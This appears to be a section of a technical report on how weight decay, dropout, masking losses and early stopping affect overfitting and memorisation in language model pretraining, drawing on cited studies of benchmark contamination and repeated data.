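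The timescale helps explain why the best weight decay was so much lower in the long runs. The last three columns below are new calculations from Han and colleagues' batch sizes, data sizes and peak learning rates.

| Model and tokens per parameter | Best weight decay | Steps in the run | Timescale in steps | Timescale as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B, 20 | 0.5 | 9,500 | 8,000 | 84% |
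| Llama-2 1B, 20 | 0.5 | 19,100 | 10,000 | 52% |
| Llama-2 4B, 20 | 1.0 | 38,100 | 6,700 | 17% |
| OLMo-2 1B, 20 | 0.6 | 14,300 | 4,200 | 29% |
| OLMo-2 1B, 140 | 0.1 | 100,100 | 25,000 | 25% |

For OLMo-2, the best weight decay differed sixfold between the short and long runs, but the averaging timescale was about a quarter of the run in both. The Llama-2 results vary more, perhaps because the values tested were far apart. Choosing a weight decay may therefore largely mean choosing how much of the run to average over, an explanation that doesn't require distinguishing strongly from weakly supported directions. The damping claim could also explain the sixfold difference, because a model trained on seven times as much data has less overfitting to prevent.

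In a moving average, old updates also fade. In the long OLMo-2 run, at a weight decay of 0.1 and the peak learning rate, an update would keep only about 2% of its direct contribution after 100,000 steps. This decay is equally fast in every direction, but later text renews patterns that many passages share far more often than those that only one passage supported. Weight decay could therefore act selectively over time. This is probably the most plausible form of the damping claim for single-pass training, although Adam's rescaling of small gradients complicates it.

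### Forgetting benchmark questions

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested how long such traces last. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training text between 4 and 144 times each, then compared the model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on questions it had never seen. The difference is a generalisation gap for a known set of examples.

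Language models can do much better on questions they saw in training than on unseen ones, even after a few exposures. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, answered 52.1% of the unseen questions correctly and 67.6% of those it had seen four times. Training on more text reduced the difference. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 exposures gave an advantage of 18 percentage points at 40 tokens per parameter but no clear advantage at 300.

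To separate forgetting from the amount of training, Bordt and colleagues then inserted the questions only during one early stretch of a run. After another 12.5 billion tokens of new text, the small model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. They also continued training from just after the insertions with four different weight decays. Forgetting was much faster with stronger weight decay. Their graph for the strongest setting covers 120 steps, while the one for a weight decay of 0.1 covers 62,500. At every setting, the model forgot faster than the shrinkage of old updates alone would imply.

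Weight decay therefore speeds up forgetting, but it isn't the only cause. Without weight decay, the model still lost most of its advantage, though somewhat more slowly, and after the same 12.5 billion tokens it kept a small advantage on the questions seen 144 times. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the insertions, the advantage levelled off above zero. Weight decay removes a memorised text much more effectively when gradients from new text are also changing the weights.

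The effect also occurs in larger models. Inserting benchmark questions four times into the training of OLMo-7B raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of this gain disappeared during the first 13% of the remaining training. Bordt and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining is fairly stable with respect to individual benchmark questions, but warn that random strings or personal information may behave differently. Such texts would be a harder test of the damping claim because they have less in common with ordinary text than benchmark questions do.

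### Repeated data

Developers increasingly repeat their data because the supply of text grows more slowly than computing power. With repetition, a gap can again open between training and validation loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes raised the validation loss while the training loss kept falling. The largest model also did worse than one less than half its size.

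Much stronger weight decay solved both problems. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each model, validation loss improved with every increase in model size. The table gives their best settings. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much of an update's direct contribution remains one pass later at the peak learning rate.

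| Model | Weight decay | Passes | Share left after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M, default weight decay | 0.1 | 8 | 93% |
| 150M, tuned | 0.8 | 16 | 16% |
| 300M, tuned | 1.6 | 16 | 3% |
| 600M, tuned | 3.2 | 8 | 9% |
| 1.4B, tuned | 3.2 | 8 | 9% |

With the default weight decay, a passage's direct contributions accumulate over successive passes. With the tuned values, most of each contribution decays before the model sees the passage again, so only patterns shared with other passages can build up. The decay slows as the learning rate falls, so this describes early training better than the end.

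This fits the damping claim well, but stronger weight decay also raises the effective learning rate, which could explain the result instead. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a version of D'Angelo and colleagues' matched runs on repeated data, to test whether raising the effective learning rate without weight decay prevents the overfitting or makes it worse.

Ensembles complicate the explanation further. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of many models trained on the same text, the members of the best ensembles usually had half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the text as the best single model. These members were individually more overfitted, but averaging them gave better predictions. Some of the harm that weight decay prevents must therefore differ from run to run, even though every run used the same examples. Models from different runs may store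 the same passage in different ways, or the harm may partly come from random variation unrelated to any particular passage.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed the benefit of strong weight decay on 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million parameters, tuning the weight decay together with the learning rate and number of passes lowered the validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, also improved with strong weight decay, from 3.60 to 3.48. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that diffusion models resist overfitting because they train on many corrupted versions of each text. The comparison by Xu, Wu and colleagues indicates that much of the diffusion models' reported advantage came from using too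 little weight decay in the ordinary models they were compared with.

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay from 0.05 to 0.4 on repeated data and found only small differences, within the range of random variation. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because their highest value was only half the lowest tuned value that Kim and colleagues found for 200 million tokens. Jha and colleagues also cite work by Lovelace and others in which a tenfold increase in weight decay cut a fitted measure of overfitting by about 70% at high repetition, but raised the loss in single-pass training.

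### Dropout in one pass and in many

Large language models are now mostly pretrained without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether this was a mistake. They trained BERT, which predicts masked words, and two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using drop probabilities of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Models without dropout had the lowest loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Early dropout, which had helped small vision transformers on ImageNet, also did worse than no dropout.

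This result is consistent with the damping claim, because a method that restricts fitting mostly does harm when there is little overfitting to prevent. It is also consistent with any other account in which dropout works by making the training data harder to fit. The failure of early dropout is more informative, because it counts against the idea that making early gradients agree more is useful in general.

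Dropout helps when training data is repeated many times. Jha and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and reduced the amount of distinct text, so that models saw it up to 1,024 times. They compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many groups of parameters for each token. Among models with 80 million active parameters, performance began to decline at about 8 repetitions for ordinary models and 4 for mixture-of-experts models. Strong dropout hurt at low repetition but greatly reduced the damage at high repetition. With strong dropout or similar masking, mixture-of-experts models did better than ordinary models even at 64 repetitions, although no method matched training on new text.

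Jha and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose when they removed a single expert. Repetition made this increase larger and dropout made it smaller, which suggests that dropout spreads what the model learns over more experts. This is different from damping, because a model can store a rare passage in many places. Dropout also spread the weight evenly over the available features in the linear calculations, however rare those features were.

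They found no benefit from clipping the gradient of a whole batch, but this is weak evidence against the damping claim because such clipping shrinks the step by the same proportion in every direction. The methods that prevented memorisation in image classifiers treated each parameter separately.

Xu, Wu and colleagues added a second loss to training that already used strong weight decay. They computed this loss on a copy of each passage with some input tokens masked. Validation loss fell at every model size, by 0.006 for the smallest model and by 0.03 (from 3.347 to 3.317) for the largest. They estimate that at larger data budgets the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text. The second loss requires extra computation at each step.

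Their theoretical model resembles the split between shared and idiosyncratic features, because each passage has a part that identifies it and a part that predicts the next token in other passages too. Ordinary training can reach a low loss by relying almost entirely on the identifying part, but masking makes that part unreliable. In the six-feature example, dropout instead moved weight from the shared feature to the individual ones, because it pulled the weights towards equality. That pull helps a model that starts out relying on individual features and hurts one that already prefers the shared feature.

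The largest improvements were on tokens that followed an unusual context, such as a rare name, a broken word or a mixture of scripts. These tokens were often common, such as "of" or a comma. We would expect this if masking made the model rely less on contexts it had memorised. However, the effect varied widely between tokens, with the loss falling by at least 1 on 6.6% of them and rising by at least 1 on 5.4%.

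### When to stop

In a single pass over new text, the data or the computing budget usually runs out before validation loss starts to rise, so early stopping has little effect. When to stop matters again when the text is repeated. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text, and *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes the benefit of further passes as levelling off quickly. The number of useful passes depends on the regulariser. Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model did best with 8 passes at the default weight decay and 16 at the tuned value.

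We would expect this if weight decay and early stopping limit the same late memorisation, because more of one would then reduce the need for the other. But on ImageNet, weight decay had increased the potential gain from stopping early. The cases are not fully comparable, because Kim and colleagues also changed the learning rate and planned a separate learning-rate schedule for each number of passes. Stopping a 16-pass run after 8 passes would end training while the learning rate was still high, and would give a worse model than a run planned for 8 passes.

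The schedule also makes early comparisons misleading. In Kim and colleagues' runs, the validation loss with strong weight decay fell more slowly at first and dropped below the default's only near the end, much as D'Angelo and colleagues saw in single-pass training. Someone who compared the two settings halfway through would have chosen the weaker default and got the more overfitted model.
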